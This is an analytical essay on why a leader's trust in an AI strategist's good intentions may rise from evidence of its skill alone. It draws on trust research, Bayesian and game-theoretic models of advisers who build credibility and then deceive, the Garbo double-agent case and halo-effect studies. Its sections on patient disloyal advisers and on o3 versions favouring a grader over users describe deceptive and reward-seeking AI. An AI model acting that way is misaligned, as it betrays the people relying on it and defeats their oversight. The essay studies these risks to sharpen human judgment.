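# Competence mistaken for benevolence in human trust of AI advisers

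## Ability, benevolence and integrity as grounds for trusting an adviser

Anyone who takes advice has to judge how skilled the adviser is and whose interests the advice serves. The same is true of advice from an AI strategist, an AI system that recommends military or political action to a leader, who then decides. A leader who has watched such a system succeed will usually think it more skilled. She may also come to believe that it means well by her, even if none of those successes tested its intentions.

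Suppose a head of government has followed all ten recommendations an AI strategist has made during a long dispute with a neighbouring state, and each turned out well. The strategist now recommends pulling two brigades back from the border before dawn. Her staff would need days to check the reasoning, and she has hours. The strategist's track record, meaning the observed series of its recommendations and their outcomes, gives her some reason to think it is skilled. It may also have left her feeling that the strategist is on her side. If evidence of skill alone produced that feeling, her trust shows carry-over, which is a rise in trust in an adviser's good intentions or principles caused solely by evidence of its ability. Judging whether she is making a mistake first requires separating her trust into its components, and most researchers who do this start from a paper about the workplace.

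### The model of Mayer, Davis and Schoorman

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) wrote *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* to distinguish trust from its causes and results, which scholars kept confusing with it. They defined trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control them. The eleventh recommendation fits this definition closely, because the leader has a great deal to lose and no time to check the advice. If she had a week and a competent staff to check it, she could follow the same advice with far less trust.

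Under this definition, neither cooperation nor predictability is enough to show trust. People cooperate with those they distrust when the other side faces a penalty for betraying them, or when the two sides' motives happen to align. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but subordinates respond by keeping bad news to themselves.

On this account, trustworthiness is a quality of the party being trusted, and it has three components. Ability is skill within a particular domain. A firm may trust a gifted analyst with calculations but not with meeting an important customer. Benevolence is the extent to which the trusting party believes the other wants to do them good, "aside from an egocentric profit motive". The standard example is a mentor who helps a protégé without any duty or reward. Integrity is adherence to principles that the trusting party finds acceptable,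 so someone who pursues profit at all costs has no integrity in the eyes of people who reject that principle. The division is old, and Mayer and colleagues point out that Aristotle's *Rhetoric* bases a speaker's standing on intelligence, character and goodwill.

The three qualities often go together, but a person can have one and lack another. A chief of staff who intends to run against a leader next year can still plan the leader's campaign superbly, and will keep doing so as long as a victory helps them both. An old friend who doesn't understand military affairs would never mislead the leader, but might still lose her the war through bad advice. Mayer and colleagues describe a milder case like the friend's, in which a kindly mentor doesn't know who in the company should hear what and damages a protégé's career by telling the wrong people.

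A principled adviser who serves another cause is harder to spot. A liaison officer from an allied government might never lie, keep every promise and know the terrain better than anyone on the leader's own staff, but still work for the ally. Similarly, an employee might not confess a serious mistake to a manager who has outstanding abilities and is known for integrity but has no particular attachment to the employee. The manager may use the information to help the company in a way that harms the employee. In the reverse case, a manager of doubtful integrity does favours for one employee that harm everyone else, and that employee may well wonder how long the favours will last. A leader whose adviser deceives parliament for her benefit is in much the same position.

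Trust also depends on the truster. People differ in their propensity to trust, a fairly stable trait that matters most before they know anything about the other party. Two leaders who see the same ten results would probably differ in how much they trust the adviser.

Trust is only a willingness to take a risk, and Mayer and colleagues separate it from the act of taking one. They propose that people act when their trust exceeds the risk they perceive in the situation. The leader might therefore trust her strategist more than ever and still refuse the eleventh recommendation because a mistake at the border would be so serious. She might also follow it with little trust in the strategist because every alternative looks worse. Acting on advice is called reliance. An observer can see it, but it is a poor guide to how much the person trusts the adviser.

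Mayer and colleagues propose that a good outcome feeds back into judgments of ability, benevolence and integrity. When an employee does well at a critical task, the manager may attribute the success to any of the three, "depending upon the situation". They don't say which situations would justify which attribution, and this leaves room for carry-over from ability to benevolence. They do expect beliefs about benevolence to form slowly through repeated dealings, and they concede that an employee may have to take a risk on a manager to find out how the manager treats someone who is vulnerable. This account is plausible for people who share an office for years and see each other in many circumstances, but less plausible for an AI system that interacts with the leader only by making recommendations.

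### Whether each ground has its own effect

The 1995 paper offered propositions without data. Colquitt, Scott and LePine tested them in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Trust Propensity* (2007), a meta-analysis that statistically pooled earlier studies. They gathered 132 independent samples of working adults from 119 articles and sorted the measures in each into the model's categories. They then corrected the correlations for the unreliability of the questionnaires and estimated how strongly each factor is associated with trust when the other three are held constant.

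| Factor | Correlation with trust | Own contribution, other three held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | .67 | .39 |
| Benevolence | .63 | .26 |
| Integrity | .62 | .15 |
| Propensity to trust | .27 | .12 |

The right-hand column is in standard deviations. Someone who rates a colleague one standard deviation higher on ability, and the same on everything else, reports trust about .39 of a standard deviation higher. All four contributions were statistically significant. Ability contributes most, but between two equally skilled colleagues, people trust the kinder and more principled one more. Colquitt and colleagues call ability the "can-do" part of trustworthiness and character the "will-do" part.

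The numbers shrink from left to right because the three grounds overlap heavily in people's ratings. Ability correlates .62 with benevolence and .66 with integrity, and benevolence and integrity correlate .68 with each other. These correlations don't establish that judgments of ability carry over to the other two grounds, because they have several possible explanations. Able colleagues may in fact be more considerate on average. The same person often filled in all the scales, which inflates correlations. There may also be a halo effect, in which one favourable judgment raises ratings of unrelated qualities. Colquitt and colleagues suspect that respondents have trouble keeping the concepts apart. Many of the studies also measured everything at a single moment, so the pooled results cannot show causation.

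The exact weights also can't be assumed to hold for a head of government and her strategist. The people judged in these studies were mostly bosses and coworkers, and the weights vary with the relationship. Integrity correlated .67 with trust in leaders and only .13 with trust in coworkers, though the coworker figure comes from just four samples. Trust correlated .42 with actual risk-taking, and ability kept a modest link of its own with risk-taking (.12) even with trust held constant. This smaller result is relevant to her case because it suggests that some people act on another's skill without the decision depending entirely on trust.

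### From colleagues to machines

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews research on people's trust in machines such as autopilots and plant controllers. Lee and See too treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but lack the time to switch it on. Much of their review concerns calibration, the match between a person's trust and what the machine can do. They describe the grounds of trust using three terms from earlier work by Lee and Moray. Performance is what the automation does, including its past reliability. Process is how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether people are using it as the designers intended. Lee and See match these to ability, integrity and benevolence respectively.

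In the leader's case, the ten outcomes are information about performance. Information about process would cover what the strategist takes into account and how it weighs a lost brigade against a lost negotiation. Information about purpose would cover what its makers built it for. If they built it to win war games and a ministry later used it as a crisis adviser, the leader could easily miss that after seeing ten good results.

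The match is close for ability and looser for benevolence and integrity. A control algorithm can suit the conditions perfectly without being honest, because it asserts nothing. For an autopilot, purpose could only mean the designer's purpose.

Lee and See also describe how people can infer process from observing performance, and purpose from analysing process. They cite evidence that trust based on an understanding of motives is less fragile than trust based on reliability alone, which gives people a reason to consider purpose. But in their account, inferring purpose from results requires examining how the system works. A leader who concludes from results alone that the strategist is on her side has skipped that examination.

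Two decades later, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) note in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* that systems which learn from data can act in ways that depart from their users' goals, and even from their developers' intentions. The designer's purpose is therefore no longer enough to justify trust. They reduce the grounds for justified trust to competence and alignment. Competence means that the system can do what it is supposed to do. Alignment means that it fits the user's values and interests, and they explain in a footnote that the term covers both integrity and benevolence.

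This coarser split is often enough for detecting carry-over, because the error is to infer everything else from skill. But it loses the distinction between the honest liaison officer and the adviser who lies on the leader's behalf. Both are imperfectly aligned with her, but she would want to guard against them differently. She should ask which options the liaison officer left out, and worry that the adviser who lies for her may also lie to her once the truth becomes inconvenient.

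### Whether an AI can be benevolent at all

Some philosophers think this vocabulary is misapplied to AI. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) set out the usual argument in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*. Being trustworthy requires the right motives, goodwill or a sense of obligation toward the one who trusts, and AI systems have none of these, so no AI system is trustworthy. On this view, AI systems are not untrustworthy either, because the concept does not apply to them. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who served on the European Commission's expert group on AI, called the group's guiding idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense".

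Ryan (2020) argues in *In AI We Trust* that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. He compares three accounts of trust. On the rational account, trusting someone means predicting that they will perform, whatever their motives. On the affective account, it means counting on their goodwill, and on the normative account, it means counting on them to do what they ought. AI can meet the conditions that all three share, since people can have confidence in it, believe it competent and be vulnerable to it. It fails the further conditions of the affective and normative accounts because it has no emotions and bears no responsibility. AI therefore satisfies only the rational account, which Ryan considers a form of reliance rather than trust. He also worries that talk of trusting machines lets the people who build and deploy them evade responsibility.

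Stamatiou and Karakonstantis, in *Should You Trust Your Voice Assistant?*, agree that an AI cannot be under an obligation to act in anyone's best interest. They go further and find it absurd that a human could be vulnerable to an AI, in the sense of being open to betrayal. (They explain that people still talk of trust because voice assistants converse, sound assured and do many different jobs, so users come to treat them as social partners.) The objection also applies to integrity. Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, define honest acts as acts that give others reason to trust, and conclude that honesty applies only to systems that are appropriate to treat as persons.

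One way to resist this argument is to doubt that AI systems lack motives. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that a wide range of theories of mental states, combined with leading theories of wellbeing, imply that certain existing systems have wellbeing, and it examines whether AI agents built on language models have beliefs and desires. The paper doesn't claim to prove the point, but the premise that AI systems have no motives now needs an argument. Another way is to point out that Ryan confined his case to narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks, and a strategist that advises on sanctions, troop movements and peace talks doesn't fit easily into that class. According to Zanotti and colleagues, *Intentional machines*, a defence of trust in medical AI by Starke and colleagues, keeps the requirement of intention but weakens the concept enough that artificial systems could meet it.

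Other accounts of trust do not require the trusted party to have motives. Zanotti and colleagues describe one by Ferrario and colleagues, in which a person first relies on a system while updating their beliefs about how well it works, and trusts it once they stop updating and simply rely on it. This description fits a leader who has had ten successes with an adviser. Zanotti and colleagues themselves accept that present systems have no motives, and propose that trust in AI is a separate notion from trust in people. Both kinds of trust involve reliability, some further assurance, and a truster who is exposed to risk. For AI, they take the further assurance to consist of features such as fairness, transparency and respect for human autonomy, which are different from loyalty to a particular person.

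The dispute matters less to the leader than it first appears. Even if Ryan is right and she can only rely on the strategist, she still has to predict what it will do the eleventh time, and for that she needs to know what goal its advice serves. A system that pursues a different goal from hers may give excellent advice whenever the two goals agree and bad advice when they conflict, so anyone who ignores its goals as irrelevant to mere reliance will predict badly. The leader is also clearly vulnerable in the plain sense of having something to lose, because two brigades are at stake. If Ryan's argument works, it shows that feelings of loyalty toward the machine are out of place and that someone else must answer for its conduct.

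Benevolence therefore needs a definition that both camps can use. From here on, it means an adviser's orientation toward the good of the person advised. An AI adviser is benevolent if its advice serves the leader's legitimate ends even where misleading her would serve another aim. The word "legitimate" ensures that an AI strategist does not count as disloyal for refusing to help her rig an election. The rest of the definition concerns what advice the system would give under various conditions, so it can be true or false of a system whether or not the system feels anything. Researchers who survey users already word their questions similarly. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026) includes a benevolence item about whether an AI assistant has "my best interests in mind", but none about affection.

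Mayer and colleagues thought of benevolence as a specific attachment to the other person, and the definition loses that element. Their model also covered only parties whom the truster perceives as acting with volition. They contrasted such parties with the weather. A farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on rain but does not *trust* the rain, because it has no volition. Since the model depends on the truster's perception, the psychology it describes, which produces carry-over, still applies to a leader who experiences her AI strategist as a counsellor, even if the philosophers who deny that it has a will turn out to be right.

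### The developer as a second object of trust

A company or a state built the strategist, and the builder's intentions must be judged separately. Manzini and colleagues, who all worked for a developer (Google or Google DeepMind), distinguish trust in an assistant from trust in its developer. In their account, an assistant deserves trust if it has the capabilities it needs and fits the user's interests. This requires developers with the competence to build such a system and the motives and commitments to make it serve the user.

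Ability and benevolence can fail separately. A developer may mean well but train a medical assistant on forum posts by people who are not doctors, and the assistant will then give persuasive but unsafe advice. Or a system may work exactly as designed but be designed to serve someone other than its user, like a holiday assistant that steers people toward airlines and hotels that have paid to be recommended. Similarly, a leader might use an AI strategist from a contractor that also sells the air defences the system keeps recommending. The strategist might be very good at its job and still serve its maker's interests in every recommendation. To judge the contractor's motives, the leader would have to look at who owns it, who else it sells to and what it asked the system to optimise, because a record of outcomes doesn't include this information.

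## What a record of success can show about an adviser's intentions

A leader cannot learn from ten good outcomes who owns the contractor behind her AI strategist, but she may learn something about the strategist itself. We can use probability theory to calculate how much the outcomes should raise her confidence in the strategist's intentions, and she makes a mistake only if her confidence rises by more than that.

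### The ten recommendations under Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a belief in the light of evidence, and it is simplest in terms of odds. A probability of 70% is the same as odds of 7 to 3, and a probability of 50% is even odds. The rule then takes one multiplication:

*odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under its rival. Evidence with a ratio of 1 should not shift belief between them, however impressive it looks.

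A record of success is evidence of ability. Suppose the strategist is either highly skilled, so that 90% of its recommendations turn out well, or average, so that 60% do. Each success is 1.5 times as probable from a highly skilled strategist as from an average one, so ten successes have a likelihood ratio of 1.5^10, or about 58. A leader who began with even odds should now be about 98% sure that the strategist is highly skilled.

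This treats the ten successes as independent trials, which overstates the evidence when they all come from one dispute. If the neighbouring state was bluffing from the start, a strategist that guessed so once could be right all ten times. If the ten successes were worth only four independent trials, the ratio would be about 5 and her confidence about 84%, which is still good reason to be impressed.

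The same rule applies to intentions. Here, an adviser is loyal if it is benevolent in the sense defined earlier. Suppose she starts out 70% sure that the strategist is loyal, because of what she knows about its makers. If a disloyal strategist would be just as skilled and would also give good advice for now, ten successes are equally probable from a loyal strategist and a disloyal one. The ratio is then 1, so she should still be 70% sure after ten successes, or even after a hundred.

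The record does give her more reason to worry. If skill and loyalty are unrelated, she began with a 15% chance that the strategist was both highly skilled and disloyal, the combination she should fear most. After ten successes, she is nearly certain of its skill, and that chance has risen to about 29%, although the probability that it is loyal hasn't changed.

### Occasions that separate loyal advisers from disloyal ones

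A good record is evidence of loyalty to the extent that a disloyal adviser would probably have produced a worse one. Suppose that 60% of a disloyal strategist's recommendations would turn out well, against 90% of a loyal one's. The same ten successes are then 58 times as likely to come from a loyal strategist as from a disloyal one, and her confidence in the strategist's loyalty rises from 70% to about 99%. This case differs from the previous one only in the assumption about how a disloyal strategist would behave.

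In practice she won't know which assumption is right. Suppose she splits her 30% doubt into a 10% chance of a clumsy disloyal strategist, which errs visibly, and a 20% chance of a patient one, which gives good advice for now. Ten successes all but rule out the clumsy one, so her confidence in the strategist's loyalty should rise to about 78%. More successes of the same sort won't raise it further, because a patient disloyal strategist would produce them too. A long record therefore mostly rules out the least dangerous disloyal advisers.

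Her confidence that the strategist is loyal can rise above 78% only through a diagnostic case, where an adviser with other aims would gain by misleading her. If the strategist's maker sells air defences, one such case is a crisis in which the best course is to buy nothing. If a disloyal strategist would mislead her in half of these cases and otherwise advise as well as a loyal one, a loyal strategist might give good advice in 90% of them and a disloyal one in 45%. Good advice is then twice as likely to come from a loyal strategist, so a single good recommendation raises her confidence from 70% to about 82%, and three would raise it to about 95%. If a disloyal strategist would mislead her nine times in ten, one good recommendation would raise it from 70% to 96%.

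The kind of situation in which the adviser succeeded therefore matters more than the number of successes. For each success, she needs to ask whether a disloyal adviser would have recommended the same thing. If so, the success is evidence only of skill.

An occasion also has to look tempting to a disloyal adviser. If a disloyal strategist suspected a check half the time and behaved well whenever it did, it would mislead her in only a quarter of the cases she regards as diagnostic. One good recommendation would then raise her confidence in its loyalty to about 76% instead of 82%. There are procedures for finding or arranging better occasions, but a record that nobody designed as a test may contain none.

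### Why a disloyal adviser would give good advice

All this depends on whether a disloyal adviser would advise well for a long time. Often it would, without any deceit, because its aims and the leader's agree so far, as with the chief of staff who plans to run against her next year. A system built to win war games might recommend the same first ten moves as one built to keep the peace, and differ only on the eleventh.

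An adviser may also build trust deliberately in order to exploit it later. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) modelled a listener who must decide whether to trust an informant with uncertain motives. The informant may be a friend, who wants what the listener wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. The listener can judge only by conduct, so accurate reports build credibility, and even an enemy has a reason to send them until the stakes are high enough to make deception worthwhile.

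In a two-round example with invented payoffs, a leader can either follow an adviser's recommendation or do nothing in each round. She gains the stake if she follows good advice and loses it to an enemy if she follows bad advice. The stake is 1 in the first round and 5 in the second. Once she catches the adviser lying, she ignores it for good.

An enemy that lies in the first round gains 1 and then has no more influence. An enemy that tells the truth first loses 1, because it has helped the leader, but gains 5 by lying in the second round, for a total of 4. So the enemy tells the truth first, exactly as a friend would, and the accurate report leaves the leader 70% confident that the adviser is a friend. She should still follow the second recommendation, because her expected gain is 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5, or 2. Even though her reasoning is correct, she has a 30% chance of losing the larger stake.

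If the stakes are reversed, with 5 first and 1 second, an enemy would lie at once, because waiting would mean giving up 5 to gain 1. An accurate first report would therefore prove that the adviser is a friend. In general, waiting benefits an enemy only if the later stake is more than twice the earlier one, because an enemy that tells the truth loses the earlier stake twice, first by forgoing the gain from a lie and again by helping the person it advises. If none of the first ten recommendations put as much at risk as pulling two brigades back from the border, a patient enemy could well have got all ten right.

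The outcome is different if the leader starts out more suspicious, with only 40% confidence that the adviser is a friend. If friend and enemy both told the truth in the first round, she would still be at 40% in the second and would refuse to follow, so the enemy would have gained nothing by helping her. In the solution, the enemy lies a third of the time in the first round, and an accurate report raises her confidence to 50%. She then follows the second recommendation two times in five, which is just often enough to make waiting as good for the enemy as lying at once. Accurate reports raise trust in this game only when the enemy might already have lied, so the suspicious leader learns something from the first round, while the trusting leader learns nothing.

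*Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987), which applies these ideas to politics, shows the same pattern over a longer relationship. In its example, a board fills a post five times. A safe candidate is worth 0.5 to the board each term. A more effective candidate is worth 1 if he follows the board's preferred policy and 0 if he follows the other one, and the board sees a one-in-three chance that he shares its preferences. For a single term, the board would hire the safe candidate. Over five terms, it hires the effective one, because even if he has his own agenda, he wants to keep the post. An effective candidate with his own agenda follows the board's policy for three terms, follows it half the time in the fourth, and does as he likes in the fifth.

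The board's confidence in him stays at one in three through the first three terms. It rises to one half only after a good fourth term, the first in which a man with his own agenda might have shown it. Salonen and Wiberg add that the board benefits from its uncertainty, since it gets several terms of excellent work from someone it would otherwise never have hired. A leader could benefit from a disloyal strategist in the same way. Its first ten recommendations were worth having, and her only problem is what she concludes from them about its loyalty.

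Leaders often start a new adviser on minor matters and move to major ones as the adviser's record grows. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, find that rising stakes are best for both sides when the possible conflict of interest is large, because a biased party with more to gain later has a reason to behave well early on. In their model the person receiving the advice has the hidden bias, so the result doesn't transfer directly to advisers. The incentive is the same as in the two-round case, though, and so is the drawback, which is that the greatest temptation comes last.

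Ettinger and Jehiel (2021), in *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, had people play a game of Sobel's type for money. In each of twenty rounds, a sender reported on something the receiver had to guess, and the receiver then found out whether the report was true. One sender in five was a computer that always told the truth. The rest were people who earned more the further off the receiver's guess was. The fifth round counted five times as much as any other. Roughly a quarter of the human senders told the truth for four rounds and then lied in the fifth, and they earned more than those who used other tactics. Most receivers who had seen no lie by the fifth round were no more cautious in it than before.

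Ettinger and Jehiel can account for these results by assuming that three quarters of the players reason coarsely. The researchers had told receivers that human senders lie about half the time overall. A coarse receiver assumes that this rate holds in every round, and so treats four ordinary rounds as four diagnostic cases. Each true report then has a likelihood ratio of 2, and four of them raise the probability of an honest computer from 20% to 80%. The actual probability was below 50%, because the computers were outnumbered by human senders who told the truth for four rounds in order to deceive in the fifth. People can learn to do better. When the researchers told receivers what the human senders stood to gain, the tactic paid well in the first two games but brought no clear advantage after that.

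### How the wish for a good reputation distorts advice

Morris (2001) shows in *Political Correctness* that even a loyal adviser may not tell the truth. He describes a social scientist who is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor way to fight racism. If she tells a policymaker this, he will think it more likely that she is racist and will discount her advice on other subjects. Because she wants him to listen to her in future, for the sake of good policy, she may recommend something she believes is wrong.

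His model has two rounds, and it is easiest to start from the last. By then nobody has a reputation to protect, so a good adviser reports honestly and a biased one always recommends the option it favours. Imagine that the leader suspects her strategist of favouring escalation. She is 70% sure that it is unbiased, she knows that its information is right 90% of the time, and before hearing it she thinks escalation and restraint equally likely to be right. If it recommends restraint, she can be certain that it is unbiased and 90% confident in the advice. If it recommends escalation, the probability that escalation is right comes to

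(1 − λ + λγ) / (2 − λ)

where λ is the probability that the adviser is unbiased and γ is the accuracy of its information. With her numbers that is about 72%. A strategist that she trusted completely could have brought her to 90%. The difference is what suspicion costs an honest adviser with something unwelcome to report, and it explains why such an adviser would want a better reputation before the last round.

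In the first round, as long as the advice carries any information, the biased adviser recommends its favoured option more often than the good adviser does. Recommending that option therefore always damages an adviser's reputation for good motives, and recommending against it always helps. Morris finds that whether the advice turns out to be correct affects how far the reputation moves, but never the direction. A good adviser who cares enough about the future will start to avoid the suspect recommendation even when it is sound, and in the extreme case the advice carries no information at all. So if a leader watches her strategist for signs of hawkishness, even a loyal strategist might fail to warn her when force is needed.

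Morris's decision maker is uncertain only about motives, but the leader is also uncertain about skill. *Good Lies* (Pavesi and Scotti, 2019) models both together. A politician consults an adviser who may be well or badly informed and, independently, may be biased toward one policy. After the first decision, the politician sees whether the advice was right and chooses whether to keep the adviser. If advisers care enough about being kept on, biased and unbiased ones both report what they know. The politician then learns as much as possible about ability but nothing about integrity. The adviser's wish to keep the job thus produces the ratio of 1 that the earlier calculation assumed.

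Pavesi and Scotti also find, more surprisingly, that the politician can be better off if biased advisers sometimes lie. A biased adviser who cares less about the future will sometimes recommend the favoured policy against her own information. This makes some decisions worse, but it also makes biased advisers wrong more often, so a politician who keeps only those who were right will more often keep an unbiased one. Suppose that both kinds have information that is right 90% of the time, and that when a biased adviser's information counts against the favoured policy, she recommends it anyway half the time. Her recommendations are then right 70% of the time, and one correct recommendation raises the politician's confidence that the adviser is unbiased from 70% to 75%. The politician benefits only if the lies come mainly from biased advisers. When an unbiased adviser lies to prove her good faith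 while the biased one reports honestly, the politician never ends up with better advisers than if everyone had told the truth.

Keeping an adviser under constant threat of dismissal improves today's advice but also hides the adviser's intentions. Skill can make this problem worse. An earlier model, *Experts, conflicts of interest, and reputation for ability* (Pavesi and Scotti, 2014), found that a higher reputation strengthens a biased expert's incentive to misreport, so a decision maker who faces a sharp conflict of interest may do better with a less reputable expert. If that result carries over to the leader, her 98% confidence in the strategist's skill gives the strategist more reason to mislead her.

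Catching a lie is also harder than the two-round case suggests, because honest advisers make mistakes. Benabou and Laroque's *Using Privileged Information To Manipulate Markets* extends Sobel's model to informants whose own information is unreliable, and finds that an opportunist can then mislead the public repeatedly without ever being fully found out. Suppose the leader's strategist fails in a diagnostic case. A loyal strategist with 90% accuracy would fail 10% of the time, and a disloyal one who misleads her in half of such cases would fail 55% of the time. Her confidence in his loyalty should drop from 70% to about 30%, which is still far from proof of disloyalty. If his accuracy were only 60%, it should drop to about 57%, because ordinary error could easily explain the failure. Known skill therefore gives her some protection, because it makes a failure harder to explain as an honest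 mistake.

### Garbo and the German High Command

Intelligence services have exploited this. Juan Pujol García, a Spaniard, worked for the British security service, MI5, under the codename Garbo, while the Germans believed he was their own agent in wartime Britain. The National Archives' *Double Agent Operations* describes how he "recruited" a wide network of imaginary agents in Britain, North Africa and Canada, and how he and his case officer, Tomás Harris, fed misinformation to his German handlers.

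The Germans would soon have stopped trusting him if he had sent only falsehoods, so the British also let him send true reports, timed so that the Germans could do little with them. Shortly before the Allied landings in North Africa in November 1942, one of his invented agents reported that a convoy had left the Clyde in Mediterranean camouflage. The letter carried a postmark from before the landings, but British intelligence held it back until it was useless. His German handlers replied that they were sorry it had come too late and that his reports were magnificent. In the early hours of D-Day, 6 June 1944, he tried to radio a warning of the invasion, again too late to make much difference. The German operators were not listening at that hour, so he could reproach them for negligence.

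The Germans concluded that they had a brilliant and devoted agent. His reports were good evidence of his ability, since someone in his network could apparently see convoys and embarkations. They were very weak evidence of his loyalty, because an agent under British control would have sent the same ones. If anything, they counted slightly against him, since true reports that keep arriving just too late are more probable from a controlled agent than from a free one. A report that was true, important and early enough to make the Allies lose a battle would have been strong evidence that he was loyal to Germany, but MI5 had every reason to make sure he never sent one.

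Three days after the landings, he used the Germans' trust to mislead them. The Local, reporting on files that Britain later released, quotes his message that the Normandy attack was "a large scale diversionary operation". He told the Germans that it was meant to draw in their reserves before a bigger assault on the Pas de Calais. The Cipher Brief's *Bodyguard of Lies* says that the German command acted on his reports and sent 22 divisions to meet the Allies at Calais. That probably gives him too much credit. A whole German army was already stationed there, and his message helped to sustain its commanders' long-held belief that the main landing would come in that area.

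Other parts of the deception supported the same story, including a fake invasion army in the Thames Estuary. Crawford (2019), in *Deceived while Rational*, finds it puzzling that such deceptions succeed. The fake army was in effect a message from a known enemy that cost little to send, and in standard game theory the receiver ignores such a message. Garbo's reports are less puzzling because the Germans didn't believe they came from an enemy. His record had convinced them that he was on their side, although nothing in it had tested whether he was.

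The second invasion never came. Even so, the Germans never discovered the double agent's deception, and they awarded him the Iron Cross, according to *UK files reveal how greatest wartime double agent tricked Nazis* in the South China Morning Post. Benabou and Laroque's point about unreliable information applies here too, because plans change in war and an honest agent could also have reported an attack that the Allies later called off.

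### Whether training makes a skilled but disloyal AI unlikely

One could object that Garbo had an employer and a plan, while an AI strategist is nothing like him, because the training that makes a system good at advising also makes it serve the people it advises. Highly skilled systems with other aims would then hardly ever arise. If this is true, it matters a great deal, but it is a claim about the leader's prior, meaning what she should believe before she looks at the record, and only facts about training can support it.

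Suppose, for example, that she believes 90% of highly skilled systems are loyal, but only 50% of average ones. With even odds on the strategist's skill, she starts at 70% confidence in its loyalty, as before. Ten successes make her 98% sure of its skill, which raises her confidence in its loyalty to about 89%. This carry-over is rational, but the successes showed her only that the system is skilled. Her confidence in its loyalty rose because of her belief about training, which also keeps that confidence from passing 90%, however many more successes she sees. If she had already known of the system's skill from its maker's tests, she would have started at 90%, and the ten successes would not have changed her confidence.

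If she believed the reverse, that 50% of highly skilled systems and 90% of average ones are loyal, the same ten successes should lower her confidence from 70% to about 51%. She can't tell from the record which belief about training is correct. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. They found that on some tasks, later versions increasingly chose what they believed an automated grader would reward over what users or developers wanted. A late version broke an explicit promise of honesty 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. But a model that pursues the grader's approval behaves just like a faithful one as long as the grader rewards what its developers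 intend.

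## How the halo effect spreads success into judgments of character

If an AI strategist succeeds ten times at tasks that never tested its loyalty, a leader should be about as sure of that loyalty as she was before, unless she has a separate reason to link loyalty with skill. In practice her confidence may rise much more than that, and the halo effect is one explanation. A good outcome makes her think well of the strategist in general, and she then uses this overall impression to judge things she has no evidence about, such as whose side the strategist is on. She never has to argue from "it was right about the border" to "it is loyal", and she would probably reject that argument if an aide put it to her in those words.

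### Thorndike's cadets and the Belgian instructor

The psychologist Edward Thorndike first defined the halo effect in 1920, after studying how officers rated their men. He thought that raters see a person as generally good or generally inferior and then "color the judgment of the separate qualities by this feeling" (quoted in Kervyn, Judd and Yzerbyt, 2009, *You want to appear competent?*). An early textbook, *Procedures in employment psychology*, reports some of his figures. When one judge rated 137 aviation cadets, the ratings of intelligence correlated .51 with those of physique, .58 with leadership and .64 with character. Across eight judges, ratings of the men's general ability as officers correlated .67 on average with ratings of their skill at flying, although flying is a highly specialised talent.

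The .64 correlation between intelligence and character is very close to what Colquitt, Scott and LePine found nearly ninety years later between ability and the other two grounds of trust. The earlier figure is open to the same doubts, since brighter cadets may really have had better characters. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, point out that such a correlation could also arise because a rater's tastes happen to coincide. A football player may like hearty men and admire the looks of brawny ones. If hearty men tend to be brawny, his ratings of likability and looks will correlate even though neither affected the other.

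Nisbett and Wilson therefore ran an experiment in which everyone rated the same man. They showed 118 students a seven-minute interview with a college instructor, a Belgian who spoke English with a strong accent. Half saw him play a warm teacher who enjoyed discussion. The other half saw him play a cold one who set weekly quizzes because he couldn't trust students to do the reading. Most of those who saw the warm version found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, and most of those who saw the cold version found them irritating. About half of the first group liked his accent, while nearly everyone in the second group disliked it. To check that he hadn't just smiled more in the warm version, the researchers showed both tapes without sound to 34 other students, who rated his looks and mannerisms almost identically. (A silent tape can't rule out a change in his accent.)

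The students didn't notice this influence, and most of those the researchers asked said that their liking for the instructor had not affected their other ratings. Students who had seen the cold version even got the influence backwards, reporting that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. When the researchers pressed them afterwards, most stuck to their denials, some heatedly. So there is little point in asking the leader whether the strategist's success has affected her view of its loyalty. She might sincerely answer that she relies on it because it is loyal, when it seems loyal to her because it has done well.

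This experiment tested a strong form of the effect, in which an overall impression changes how people judge qualities they can observe. Nisbett and Wilson also describe a weaker form, in which people assume that someone they like has good qualities they know little about. The leader's mistake requires only the weaker form, because she has never been able to observe the strategist's loyalty. But the experiment varied the Belgian's manner, not his success. The studies that come closest to testing the effect of a track record change only the result that participants are told about.

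### Groups that heard they had done well

In 1975, Barry Staw published the experiment that began this line of research. According to Moody's *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Performance-Cue Bias* (2005), Staw had 60 undergraduates work in groups on a financial puzzle for half an hour and then gave each group an invented result. Students who heard that their group had "done quite well" rated it as more cohesive and better at communicating than did students who heard the opposite. In a follow-up, another 60 students only read and listened to a description of a group at work, and a report of success raised their ratings in the same way. Staw was mainly worried about survey research, because a finding that successful teams are close-knit may reflect only people's belief that they are.

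His students were strangers who had half an hour together, so they had little besides the result to judge by. Downey, Chacko and McElroy repeated the experiment in 1979 with groups that had a shared history. According to McElroy (1979), in *The Attribution Process and Organization Research*, the history made no difference to the effect. This is evidence that a leader will not become immune to the effect by working with her strategist for longer.

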